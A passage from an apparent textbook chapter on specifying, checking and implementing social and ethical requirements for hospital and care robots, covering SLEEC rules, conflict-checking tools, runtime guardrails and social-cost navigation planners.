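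Other rules can lead to different actions under the two readings. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and follow a diet in a rehabilitation centre. Under one of them, if the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. There are three exceptions, in this order:

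- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they are and what they would like to do.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

A patient might complete every repetition but hurt a knee. If the last true defeater decides, the robot alerts the nurse. If each defeater applies only when the one before it is true, the robot shows the next exercise, because the patient did enough repetitions. De Sanctis and colleagues say that the last true defeater takes priority, but also that the robot considers physical problems only after it has given encouragement. They add that the robot's main program should deal with severe problems, outside these rules. A team should write down which reading it is using and work through every combination of conditions with a nurse.

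The delivery rule has another timing problem. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a patient examination that doesn't go ahead if the patient is stressed when the rule is triggered. If the delivery rule is read the same way, the robot has to check only on arrival whether staff are occupied. If a nurse answers the telephone 20 seconds later, the robot can talk over the call without breaking the rule. The team could require the robot to check again just before it speaks.

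The language also has an "otherwise" clause, which sets a fallback for when the robot does not carry out a response in time. For example, the robot could turn on a light if a network failure stops it from sending the message. But a message counts as sent even if nobody reads it, so the team needs a separate rule, triggered by an unanswered message, to keep tablets from sitting in the drawer through a long call.

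### Deciding when staff are occupied

Before the robot can use staffOccupied, somebody has to define it and find a sensor for it. Calinescu and colleagues describe userOccupied as a check on whether the user is busy with personal activities that the robot should not interrupt. This description explains the purpose of the measure, but not how the robot would recognise such an activity.

At the invented station, the team might decide that staffOccupied is true when the station's telephone line is in use, or when a microphone has picked up speech within three metres of the robot in the last ten seconds. Engineers can build this and testers can check it. But it differs from what the porters were judging in several ways:

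- A nurse who is silently counting tablets appears to be free, although this may be the worst time to interrupt her.
- A nurse who has been on hold for ten minutes appears to be occupied, although she might welcome the distraction.
- Two colleagues discussing their holidays look the same as two colleagues discussing a patient.
- If one nurse is on the telephone and another is free, the robot treats both as occupied.

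The definition also treats being occupied as a yes or no, when it is a matter of degree. The nurse who pointed to the counter was too busy to talk but could still give an instruction. A scale with "free", "can glance" and "do not disturb" would preserve some of this distinction. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes representing SLEEC rules with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The robot could then treat a nurse as 0.7 occupied, but someone would still have to decide how occupied is too occupied for an announcement, and that number would be harder to explain to the nurse.

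More sensors would capture more of the situation but could intrude on privacy. Townsend and colleagues note that a motion sensor with a camera threatens privacy more than one that uses infrared or ultrasound. A microphone at a nurses' station could pick up patients' names and diagnoses, and staff may suspect that managers are listening. The team could instead give nurses a "do not disturb" button. This would let nurses judge for themselves when they shouldn't be interrupted, but they would have to remember to press it, and the busiest nurse is probably the most likely to forget.

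Any definition of "occupied" will sometimes be wrong, so the team should decide which mistake is worse. If the robot wrongly treats a nurse as occupied, she gets a message instead of an announcement, and a routine delivery may wait a little longer. If it wrongly treats her as free, it interrupts her. On a busy ward like the oncology unit in Mutlu and Forlizzi's study, it would make sense to treat doubtful cases as occupied. Staff on a calmer ward might prefer the announcement.

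The requirement should record what the definition leaves out. For example, if it includes "Does not detect silent medication preparation", testers know what to try and ward staff know what to expect.

### Tracing a requirement back to the ward

A traceability table links each requirement to the evidence for it and the test that will check it. The table below is for the invented station, and D1 is the delivery rule with the missing time limits added. Each requirement's owner is responsible for it and can approve changes to it.

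| Observation | Interpretation | Norm | Requirement | Sensor needed | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 16 of 19 deliveries to a busy nurse, the porter silently held up the bag | He lets her judge when to deal with it | Nobody talks over a nurse for a routine delivery | D1, first "unless": send a message within 1 minute | Telephone-line signal and microphone | Ward manager | Deliver vitamins during a staged call |
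| In the other three, he spoke, and the bags had urgent stickers | Waiting could harm the patient | An urgent drug justifies an interruption | D1, second "unless": announce aloud within 1 minute | Urgent mark in the pharmacy system | Chief pharmacist | Repeat the staged call with an urgent drug |
| A nurse pointed to the counter without ending her call | She decides how the delivery will wait | The person interrupted can postpone a delivery | D2: when NurseDefers then WaitAtSide within 10 seconds | Reply button on the nurse's device | Ward manager | A nurse presses "later" as the robot arrives |
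| None; staff described a resuscitation in a walk-through | A team with a trolley can't steer round a robot | Everyone clears the way | D3: when ResuscitationCall then ClearCorridor within 20 seconds | Link to the emergency call system | Head of resuscitation | Drill with an empty trolley on each ward |

As with field notes, keeping observation and interpretation separate lets people challenge one without challenging the other. A porter might agree that he held up the bag but say he only wanted someone to take it from him. The norm and the requirement would then need review, even though the observation was correct.

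The table also helps when the hospital changes. Suppose the pharmacy starts putting urgent stickers on half its bags to speed up deliveries. The robot would interrupt calls all day while still complying with D1. Anyone who looked up D1 in the table would find that it depends on urgent stickers meaning that delay could harm a patient, and that the chief pharmacist is the person to ask.

De Sanctis and colleagues link each of their nine rules to ethical principles and label it as social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. This explains why a rule exists but does not connect it to anything that happened in a rehabilitation centre. Links can also be missing between requirements and the system's behaviour. Calinescu and colleagues say that connecting broad concepts, such as consent, to the detailed actions of a working system is an open challenge. A hospital team can keep a table of these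 links by hand for 20 requirements, but would probably struggle with several hundred.

### Findings that call for training, staff or a different room

Some findings call for changes to how the hospital works rather than to the software. One way to identify them is to ask whether the problem would remain if the robot followed every rule perfectly. For example, a politer message won't help if the only nurse on the night shift has no time to unload the drawer. The hospital has to assign someone else, change the delivery times or stop night deliveries.

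The interruption studies that Sommerville and colleagues collected also suggest changes to how work is organised. An employer could assign paperwork and enquiries to different people or different shifts, and could screen calls before they reach busy staff. The university office needed no software requirement to keep visitors from seeing students' confidential records, because its desks face the door and visitors see the backs of the screens.

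At the invented station, a silent robot needs a place to wait where it won't startle patients or block a bed. A marked bay that nurses can see from the telephone would solve this and also serve part of the raised bag's purpose. Training suits problems caused by missing knowledge, such as staff not knowing that the robot stops for safety or where its messages appear.

But training is also the easiest answer for a hospital that doesn't want to pay for a better one. Aethon's customers could have trained oncology nurses to expect TUG's announcements, but the robot would still have talked over their calls. If training only teaches people to put up with a fault, the finding should go back to the engineers.

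Changes to staffing and rooms should go in the same table as the software requirements, each with an owner and a test. Otherwise, the robot may arrive before anyone has cleared the waiting bay. The test for the bay could be whether a bed can pass while the robot is parked there.

### Decisions to leave with people

Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, point out that choosing between values such as safety and autonomy often requires moral judgement and compromise. People can make some of these choices in advance and write them as rules, as the team did when it decided that an urgent drug justifies an interruption. This works when only a few facts matter and the robot can detect them.

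Letting the robot judge works less well when the answer depends on the patient. The robot could estimate urgency from the drug's name and the time it is due, which would sometimes catch an urgent delivery that the pharmacy forgot to mark. But a late dose may be trivial for one patient and dangerous for another, and the pharmacist or nurse is more likely to know which. The delivery rule therefore leaves that judgement to the pharmacy, and the robot only reads the pharmacy's mark. The hospital should still give nurses a way to change it.

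A rule can also require the robot to hand a decision to a person. When the rehabilitation robot detects a physical problem, it suspends the session and a nurse decides whether the patient should continue. This is sensible for injuries, but each handover takes a nurse's time, so a robot that handed over every decision would recreate the problem the hospital was trying to solve.

Townsend and colleagues accept that some conflicts have no resolution, and that people then need a policy for how to proceed. They also cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. The specification therefore needs a safe default for situations nobody anticipated. If a patient at the invented station asks the robot to open the drawer, saying the tablets inside are hers, the robot should keep the drawer locked and call a nurse.

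## Checking the requirements for conflicts and gaps

Under D1, the delivery rule for the invented nurses' station, the robot must announce an urgent drug aloud within a minute. Suppose the hospital's lawyer adds that the robot must not speak for five minutes after a visitor comes near, because an announcement could reveal a patient's illness. An engineer adds that the robot must leave for its charger within two minutes of its battery running low. Each rule is sensible by itself, but if an urgent antibiotic arrives just after a visitor walks up, the robot must both speak within one minute and stay silent for five. If the battery runs low while a nurse is on the telephone, the robot leaves for its charger still carrying her patient's tablets.

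These rules address different dangers: a late dose, an overheard announcement and a robot stranded in a corridor. Their writers did not consider two of these happening at once, and someone who reads the rules one at a time probably won't either. Twenty rules make 190 pairs to check, and some faults involve three rules.

Conflicts can also depend on the order of events. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* describes two rules for a system that monitors patients' vital signs. One keeps outdoor tracking on once it has started, and the other stops it if the patient changes their consent settings to disallow it. The rules conflict only if the patient makes this change during a walk, so a team that tested each rule separately would miss the conflict.

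### Four kinds of fault

Software can search for such combinations. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines four kinds of fault it can look for.

| Fault | Meaning | Example at the invented station |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot cannot obey all the rules | An urgent drug arrives just after a visitor comes near |
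| Redundancy | Removing a rule would not change what the robot may do | One rule allows five minutes to announce an urgent drug, but D1 already requires it within one |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something unacceptable | Nobody reads the robot's message, and the tablets stay in the drawer all night |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the robot needs to be able to do | The drawer opens only for the nurse who ordered the drug, so nobody on the next shift can take it out |

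Redundant requirements can cause trouble later. If the ward decides that urgent deliveries at night should be announced by message and changes only D1, the duplicate will still make the robot speak. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* nevertheless leaves redundancies until last, because they are the least severe fault and depend on how the team resolves the conflicts.

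Software can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To find the other two faults, it also needs people to list what must never happen and what must remain possible.

### A care robot that could not call for help

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate two of these faults with ALMI, a prototype robot that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It helps the person cook a simple pasta dish and can call emergency support. Under rule R2, the robot must call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Under rule R3, it must call within four minutes of finding the person on the floor, unless the person does not agree to a call, in which case it must make no call for four minutes. R2 protects the person from fire, and the exception in R3 respects their autonomy.

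Suppose the person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, so that R3 forbids a call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3. The ban covers that whole period, so the robot has to break one of the rules. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the call is due by minute 5, and the robot can make it after the ban ends. The rules clash whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, because the call is then due by minute 4, when the ban ends. These figures use the rules in the paper's table. The paper's explanation gives the ban as three minutes, which would shorten the window for a clash to one minute.

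Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds at the time of the fall or later, the call is due at minute 2 at the earliest, so the robot has at least a minute to make it after the ban ends.

But the alarm can also sound before the fall. If it sounds 90 seconds before and the robot has not yet called, the deadline is 30 seconds after the fall, when even the shorter ban is still in force. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this conflict, but R2 doesn't require an immediate call. It might be better to lift the ban whenever a smoke alarm sounds. A fire can endanger the neighbours too, so one person's refusal is a weak reason not to report it.

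R3 is also over-restrictive even when there is no smoke, because it prevents the robot from doing part of its job. An unconscious person cannot agree to a call, so the rule treats them like someone who has refused and forbids the robot to get help. The ban ends after four minutes, but nothing then requires the robot to call.

To fix this, Calinescu and colleagues add a measure called userResponsive, which is true if the person responds to the robot. The repaired rule, R3', combines both changes.

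| Person on the floor | Original rule R3 | Repaired rule R3' |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but does not agree | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The repair requires a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a deep-learning system to check for a response. This takes several seconds, but the rule language assumes that the value of a measure is available immediately, so engineers have to decide what the robot does while it waits. The robot may also call for help unnecessarily if a deaf person doesn't hear the question, or leave an unconscious person without help if it mistakes a voice on the television for an answer. The second mistake is more serious, so it would make sense to treat a doubtful answer as no response.

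R3' still leaves open whether the robot should eventually call when someone refuses help. It forbids a call for the first minute, then neither forbids nor requires one. A team that wanted the robot to call eventually, as most ACCOMPANY participants did, could list "still on the floor after half an hour, and nobody knows" as unacceptable. A checker would then report that the rules are insufficient.

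### How a repair can get lost

The same paper also describes a guardrail, a separate check that blocks or changes an action while the robot is running, for R3'. As described, the guardrail prevents an emergency call unless the person agrees or something more important applies, such as a smoke alarm. The description doesn't mention whether the person is responsive. An engineer who built the guardrail from it would bring back the original fault, leaving the robot unable to call for help for an unconscious person.

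The description also includes an exception for smoke alarms that is missing from R3' itself. These are probably slips in a short summary, but someone in a hospital could easily make them too when explaining the rules to a supplier or putting them on a training slide. Engineers should work from the approved rule, not a summary of it. The team should also keep each fault as a test case, so that someone rechecks cases like the unconscious person after every change.

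### Two ways to search for faults

*Toolkit for specification, validation and verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) presents SLEEC-TK, a tool that uses process algebra, a mathematical notation for events that happen in sequence or at the same time. The tool translates each rule into a process that defines which events can happen next. Time advances in equal steps called "tocks". The tool then combines two rules so that an event they share can happen only when both allow it. A program called a model checker explores every sequence of events that remains possible. If it reaches a point where nothing more can happen, or where time can pass but no event can occur, the rules conflict.

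For ALMI, one such sequence is a fall, a refusal, a smoke alarm and then two minutes without a call. Under R2, time cannot pass the deadline until the robot calls, but R3 forbids the call. The model checker reports the sequence as a counterexample, which shows the team how the problem arises.

SLEEC-TK compares rules two at a time and skips pairs that have no events in common. In 2025, Getir Yaman and colleagues tested SLEEC-TK on 21 rules for a dressing robot. Only 49 of the 210 possible pairs needed checking, which took less than 40 minutes on a large server. When the researchers made every deadline eight times longer, the redundancy check did not finish within six hours, because the number of possible sequences grows with the number of time steps. A hospital with some deadlines in seconds and others in days could have the same problem.

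LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that Feng and colleagues developed, considers all the rules together. It translates them into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "for every smoke alarm, there is a call no more than two minutes later". A satisfiability checker then looks for a timeline of events that makes a whole list of statements true, or proves that none exists. By changing the list, the tool can look for different faults:

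- **Conflict:** look for a situation in which a rule applies but the other rules block the required response.
- **Redundancy:** look for a timeline that breaks one rule and obeys all the others. If there is none, that rule is redundant.
- **Insufficiency:** add something unacceptable to the list. If a timeline exists, the rules allow it to happen.
- **Over-restrictiveness:** add something the robot must be able to do. If no timeline exists, the rules prevent it.

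Feng and colleagues give an example of over-restrictiveness in which a robot must call support within ten minutes of a fall and leave the person within 15 minutes of calling. The two rules are compatible, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the team also wants it to stay for at least half an hour, it cannot meet all three requirements.

A team could usefully run both tools, because LEGOS-SLEEC can find faults that involve three or more rules, while SLEEC-TK can also check a robot's design. However, LEGOS-SLEEC does not find every conflict. The 2024 version looks for cases where a response is already blocked when the rule applies, so it can miss cases where the robot gets stuck later. If it reports no problems, that is good evidence, but not proof, that the rules are consistent.

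### Checking a design against the rules

Even if the rules are consistent, engineers can design a robot that breaks them. SLEEC-TK can check a design against the rules if it is drawn in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software. The model checker looks for forbidden actions that the design allows and required responses that come too late.

Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design for ALMI in which the engineers had inadvertently let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. In the counterexample, the robot tells the person that it is mealtime and goes to fetch the ingredients. The person then falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand, and another two minutes pass before the person agrees to a call and the robot makes it. R3 allows four minutes, so the call is a minute late. The engineers can see from this sequence which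 steps caused the delay, which they could not learn from a result that said only "failed".

The result is reliable only if the timings in the model are accurate. If the engineers had assumed that the robot could interrupt its errand immediately, the design might have passed, even if a real robot carrying a pan of boiling water needed three minutes to put it down safely.

A counterexample also doesn't tell the team what to change. In the evaluation by Getir Yaman and colleagues, the dressing robot's design broke one of the rules they checked, which gave a user who abandoned dressing two minutes to agree to try again before the robot called support. The engineers had also required the robot to call within one minute if the user fell and agreed to a call. When both situations occurred together, the design could not meet both limits. An expert judged the one-minute deadline too strict, so the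 solution was to relax it. This removes the contradiction, but someone who has fallen may wait longer for help because of a rule about dressing. It would probably be better to keep the one-minute deadline and make falls an exception to the two-minute wait.

### What the tools found in practice

In 2024, Feng and colleagues ran the largest test. Eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist, a psychologist and three engineers, worked in small groups to write 233 rules for nine systems. The systems included ALMI, the dressing robot, a system for directing emergency patients and a drone that treats diseased trees. The groups reviewed their rules by hand before running LEGOS-SLEEC, which took less than a minute per system.

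The tool found 38 cases of insufficiency, 20 conflicts, eight redundancies and two cases of over-restrictiveness, according to the paper's results table. These add up to 68 genuine faults, although the abstract says 62. Each conflict depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the system could measure, which helps explain why the manual review missed it. The groups added a rule in 60% of the repairs and removed one in only 10%.

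The groups discussed some of the gaps at length, including whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors tracking their health. The tool could show that the rules allowed this, but whether to prevent it depends on how people weigh safety against a patient's right to refuse monitoring. The groups decided that six of the gaps the tool reported did not matter.

These results show that the method can find faults people have overlooked, but without a comparison group they don't show how much better it is than another careful review. The people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, though they worked separately from those who built the tool. They estimated that using the tool instead of the manual review would have saved at least ten hours.

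SLEEC-TK found three conflicts and six redundancies in the rules for the dressing robot. The conflicts arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule but used different names for what the robot could do. These conflicts had little to do with values, and a shared glossary would have prevented some of them.

Newer versions focus on making the results easier to understand. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) removed irrelevant information from the tool's reports. For a conflict in the ALMI rules, the old report listed 15 measures, while the new one listed only the three that people used. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each resolved faults faster with the new version, partly because it also completed rules as they typed. It helped less with gaps, for which the new report lists existing rules that might be relevant. This list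 was useful when it contained three rules but not when it contained nine.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) adds a language model to explain the counterexamples from process algebra. These can be hard to read because a typical one is a list of event names followed by a row of tocks. Given the rules, the counterexample and a description of the system, the language model describes the problem in everyday language and suggests two ways to fix it.

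Two small groups of experts in fields such as law and ethics tried the aid. Each had 25 minutes to repair a set of rules with four faults. With the aid, both groups fixed all four, one of them in half the time. They then worked on a different set without it, and each fixed only two faults before time ran out. Practice can't explain the difference, because the groups used the aid first, but tiredness might. Two groups are also too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

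The participants had some trouble with the syntax of the suggested rules. The checker can catch syntax errors when the team runs it again, but it can't catch a suggestion that resolves a conflict in the wrong way. For example, deleting R2 would end the conflict between ALMI's rules but leave the robot with no duty to report a fire. Someone who understands why each rule exists should approve every change.

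*The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) is a tutorial that uses the dressing robot as its example, from writing the rules to checking the robot's design. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) demonstrates another tool for managing such rules. A tutorial or a demonstration can't show whether a hospital team with ordinary deadlines would find the tools worth the effort.

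### What no checker can show

A checker can't establish whether the rules are the right ones. If the invented robot had to announce every patient's name and diagnosis at full volume, the specification would still be consistent as long as no other rule forbade this. D1 could also pass every check even if the pharmacy put urgent stickers on half its bags, because the software doesn't test whether the stickers mean what the team intended.

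A checker also cannot show that the list of rules is complete. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) calls precise, consistent and complete requirements a necessary starting point for verification, but adds that what is obviously reasonable to people is very difficult to write down. A checker can find an insufficiency only if someone has described the unacceptable outcome, such as tablets sitting in the drawer during a shift change. Field notes, complaints and the guide words from a hazard analysis are good sources for a list of these outcomes, and people who did not write the rules should help to draw it up.

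The software also depends on people using words consistently. Troquard and colleagues point out that in the rule about opening curtains, a user "tells" the robot to do something and the robot "tells" the user why it won't. The word means "asks" in the first case and "says" in the second, and an engineer has to notice this before translating the rule into logic. Using different names for the same action can hide a conflict. If a nurse's rule requires "AnnounceAloud" and a lawyer's rule forbids "SpeakNearVisitor", SLEEC-TK will find no shared event and won't compare the rules.

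Facts about the building can be missing too. At the invented station, D2 requires the robot to wait at the side when a nurse presses "later", and D3 requires it to leave the corridor during a resuscitation. The checker treats these as unrelated actions that the robot can perform together. If the waiting bay is in the corridor, the robot cannot do both, and the team has to add that fact before the checker can find the conflict.

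## Building the requirements into the algorithm

Suppose the team at the hypothetical nurses' station has moved the waiting bay out of the corridor, and the checker finds no more conflicts. The robot's behaviour still hasn't changed, because its software doesn't use the rules yet. Engineers have to decide which part of the program will carry out each requirement. Their choice affects how strictly the robot follows the requirement and how easily the ward can change it later.

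Engineers can build social requirements into an algorithm in four main ways. A guardrail blocks or replaces any action that would break a rule. A social cost is a number that engineers add to route planning to make the software less likely to choose socially unwelcome paths. In imitation, software learns from examples of what skilled staff did. Engineers can also write principles for a general-purpose model and let it judge each situation. Such a model, Gemini for example, is an AI system that can interpret ordinary language and images.

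| Mechanism | Kind of requirement it suits | Example at the invented station | What the robot must sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | A firm rule with a clear trigger | Keep the drawer locked unless a nurse has identified herself | Who is at the drawer |
| Social cost | A matter of degree, which the robot can trade against distance or time | Give people more room in the corridor | Where people are and which way they are going |
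| Imitation | A judgement that staff make well but can't fully explain | Choose which of several waiting deliveries to make first | Whatever the staff took into account |
| Written principles | Situations nobody listed in advance | Respond to a visitor who asks the robot to fetch a chair | Enough of the scene to interpret the request |

Matching a requirement to the wrong mechanism causes problems. If unlocking the drawer for the wrong person carried only a social cost, a long enough delay could outweigh it, and the robot would hand a patient's tablets to a visitor to save time. A guardrail that kept everyone at least 1.2 metres away would stop the robot whenever the corridor was crowded, much as the safety stop did in the Danish basement.

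### What the robot has to sense first

All four mechanisms fail if the robot misreads the situation. If its microphone misses a quiet conversation, the guardrail lets the announcement through. If its sensors miss a patient in a wheelchair, the planner adds no penalty for passing close to her.

A robot may need to sense a lot to apply a single word in a rule. For the rule about opening curtains, Assadi and Inverardi replace "dressed" with a score. In their example, a T-shirt counts for 0.4, trousers for 0.5, a nightgown for 0.8 and a dress for 1. The robot treats the user as dressed if the total reaches 0.8, so a T-shirt and trousers are enough, but socks and a hat are not. The user can choose the scores and the threshold to fit her own idea of modesty. But the robot has to recognise each garment, probably with a camera pointed at someone who may be undressed.

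"Highly distressed" is harder. Assadi and Inverardi estimate distress from age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate. For a 40-year-old, they class a heart rate of 90 to 153 beats a minute as medium. A frightened patient and one who has just climbed the stairs could both have a heart rate in that range, so the robot would need some other clue to tell them apart.

### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

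De Sanctis and colleagues built a guardrail to enforce the nine rules of their rehabilitation robot, using three programs that run alongside the robot's own software. A monitor converts sensor data into the conditions that the rules use, such as whether the patient is exercising. An enforcer applies the rules to those conditions and determines what the robot must do. An executor turns these requirements into tasks and sends them to the robot, where they override any tasks it had planned. The robot's software still plans its work and deals with faults.

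This separation lets a hospital upload new rules while the robot is running, without rewriting the rest of its software. The ward at the invented station could change how the robot announces deliveries at night without waiting for an update from the manufacturer. It could upload a bad rule just as quickly, so each change still needs the conflict checks and the owner's approval.

A guardrail must also specify what the robot does instead of the blocked action. If it only silenced the robot whenever a nurse was on the telephone, nobody would learn that the drug had arrived. D1, the delivery rule, avoids this by having the robot send a message. Timing also matters. De Sanctis and colleagues require the robot to be in a stable state before it switches tasks, which should prevent it from abandoning a trip halfway through an elevator door.

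They tested the system on 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions, and it chose the expected action every time. The response took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. Processing time rose roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but the program that evaluates the rules needed only about 15 milliseconds for a set of 40 rules with two clauses each. A delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference to an announcement, but a robot moving at 0.6 metres a second covers about six centimetres in that time, so the emergency stop should not have to wait for the enforcer.

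The test is weaker evidence of how the robot would behave on a ward, because the researchers supplied the conditions directly instead of having the robot sense them. They also demonstrated the exercise rule on a humanoid robot called ARI, but this prototype could not yet apply time limits, which D1 needs. The evaluation did not involve patients.

The expected answers also depended on how the researchers interpreted their own rules. The rules were ambiguous about the patient who completes every repetition but hurts a knee. In the researchers' code, the robot shows this patient the next exercise instead of alerting the nurse, and a test of that case would count this as a success. A perfect score shows that the software follows the rules as its designers understood them, but a nurse still has to check whether their interpretation is sensible.

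### Putting a number on personal space

Rules with a clear trigger work poorly for distance, because there is no exact point at which a robot becomes too close. Proxemics, the study of how people use the space between them, offers rough guidance. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) uses four zones that Edward Hall described in the 1960s. The intimate zone extends to 0.45 metres from a person, the personal zone to 1.2 metres and the social zone to 3.6 metres, with the public zone beyond that.

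A planner that treated these boundaries as walls would get stuck in any narrow corridor. Engineers often use a cost that falls smoothly with distance instead. A common choice is the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve:

C(d) = A exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the robot and the person, A is the cost at zero distance, and σ determines how quickly the cost falls as the robot moves away. With A = 100 and σ = 0.6 metres, the cost is about 60.7 at 0.6 metres and 13.5 at 1.2 metres.

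Suppose the invented robot can pass a patient at 0.6 metres, or take a wider route that passes her at 1.2 metres and adds half a metre of travel. The planner adds up the length of each route in metres and the social cost multiplied by a weight, w, then picks the lower total. It prefers the wider route when:

60.7w > 0.5 + 13.5w

This is true once w exceeds about 0.0106. At a weight of 0.005 the robot brushes past the patient, and at 0.02 it goes round her. At 0.05 it would detour by up to 2.4 metres to give her the extra room.

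The example counts the social cost only once, at the point where the robot is closest to the person. Planners usually add it up along the whole route, so travelling beside someone for ten metres gives a higher total than crossing their path. The formula also treats every side of a person alike, although people may mind a robot more when it crosses in front of them.

### Who should set the weight

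The weight expresses how much extra travel a person's comfort is worth, so neither the formula nor Hall's zones can supply it. A high weight makes a nurse and her patient wait longer for a drug, while a low weight makes people in the corridor less comfortable. An engineer who tunes the robot for punctual deliveries will tend to choose a low weight, perhaps without noticing that this favours the nurse and patient over the people in the corridor.

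Choosing A and σ involves the same judgement as choosing w. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling w. Reducing σ to 0.3 metres makes the cost fall so quickly with distance that the robot takes the wider route only if w exceeds about 0.037. A hospital therefore approves a particular behaviour only if it fixes A and σ as well as w.

It would be better to ask the ward how far the robot should detour to give someone on crutches another 60 centimetres of space, because people can answer that question. The ward manager should decide this with staff and patient representatives, within limits set by whichever body is accountable for the robot. Engineers can then calculate the weight and demonstrate its effect with a real robot, because few people can picture a difference of 60 centimetres. The traceability table should include the value and list the ward manager as its owner.

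The ward might want a higher weight near people with walking frames and a lower one when the robot carries an urgent drug. The minimum distance needed for safety should be a fixed limit outside this trade-off, so that the algorithm cannot accept a collision in exchange for a shorter trip.

At 0.6 metres a second, a half-metre detour takes less than a second, so a generous weight on keeping away from people adds little delay. During visiting hours, though, a very high weight may make the robot hesitate or stop and get in people's way.

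### Eight controllers in a small room

In a study published in November 2026, Trepella and colleagues compared several ways of making this trade-off, using a wheeled robot around real people. The robot faced eight situations, including passing someone in a hallway, overtaking, crossing paths and turning into a narrow passage. In one, a "curious person" deliberately kept blocking its way. The researchers tested each of eight controllers, the programs that steer the robot, five times in each situation, making 320 runs in total.

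Six of the controllers were versions of two ordinary planners. The dynamic window approach (DWA) scores the speeds and turns the robot could choose next. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) simulates many possible movements over a short period and favours the best ones. Each planner ran in three versions:

- One treated people only as obstacles.
- One added a Gaussian cost that was higher in front of a person, to discourage the robot from crossing their path.
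- One added a cost from the social force model, which treats pedestrians as if their goals pull them forward while obstacles and other people push them away. The cost is the total size of the pushes between the robot and the people around it.

The last two controllers had no separate planner. One steered directly by the social force model, and the other used ORCA, a geometric method of avoiding collisions that assumes both parties will adjust their course.

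The robot reached its goal in 278 of 320 runs. It ran out of time in 24 of the others and hit a person in seven. DWA with the Gaussian cost was the most reliable, succeeding in all 40 of its runs. Trepella and colleagues judged MPPI with the social force cost to have the best overall balance, and participants rated it highest in four of the eight situations. The robot tended to waver when either crowd model steered it alone.

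The Gaussian version's perfect record is weaker evidence that social costs help than it appears, because DWA without any social cost failed only once in 40 runs and participants gave the two versions similar ratings. The Gaussian version even came closer to people when overtaking, at 0.37 metres on average compared with 0.49 metres for DWA without a social cost.

In the narrow turn, the social force cost helped MPPI but hurt DWA. Adding it raised MPPI's successes from three of five runs to all five. It lowered DWA's from five to one, because the robot stopped at the corner just as a pedestrian appeared. A team therefore can't choose a social cost separately from the planner.

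That cautious version of DWA also kept the greatest distance from people in the narrow turn, averaging 0.83 metres at the closest point. Participants still preferred plain MPPI, although it came within 0.50 metres and failed twice. Greater distance went with higher safety ratings in some of the simpler situations, such as passing in a hallway. But the results from the narrow turn suggest that people also care whether a robot moves smoothly and gets out of the way, as they did at the airport Brown and colleagues studied.

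With five runs for each combination, few of the differences were statistically significant. The only significant difference in the participants' ratings was in how natural the movement looked in the narrow turn. A hospital could therefore reasonably use the rankings to shortlist options for its own trials, but it would still need to run those trials.

The setting was also much easier for the robot than a ward. The test area measured four by five metres, and the 30 volunteers were aged 20 to 40, averaging 27. About three-quarters were men, and most had some familiarity with robots. Ten cameras tracked markers round the volunteers' necks to within millimetres, and the robot received these positions. On a ward, it would have to find people with its own sensors, which may fail to detect someone behind a trolley.

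### Why the study left out learned policies

Trepella and colleagues had intended to include controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Most of those trained with social costs failed to reach their goals outside simulation. Another popular model could make only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer, while the other controllers made 20 a second. A faster computer might fix that delay, but not the failures outside simulation.

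More recent work tries to make training less artificial. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, trained a policy on simulated pedestrians who gradually became less cooperative. In a crowd of 20 who each had about a 70% chance of reacting to a robot they could see, the policy reached its goal in 99% of runs. When that chance fell to 30%, the policy's success rate dropped to 94%, while ORCA's dropped from 97% to 78%. This matters in hospitals, where a patient watching her own feet may not step aside. But these results come from simulation, and the test on a real robot mainly showed that the policy could run on one.

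Designers who train a robot's behaviour still have to make a value judgement about personal space. The reward that Shen and colleagues used penalises the robot for proximity only when it comes within 25 centimetres of a person, well inside Hall's intimate zone. That may be enough to prevent collisions, but ward staff would probably want more room for patients. An engineer can change a planner's weight in a settings file, but the team would have to retrain and retest a learned policy.

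### When staff rush to a patient

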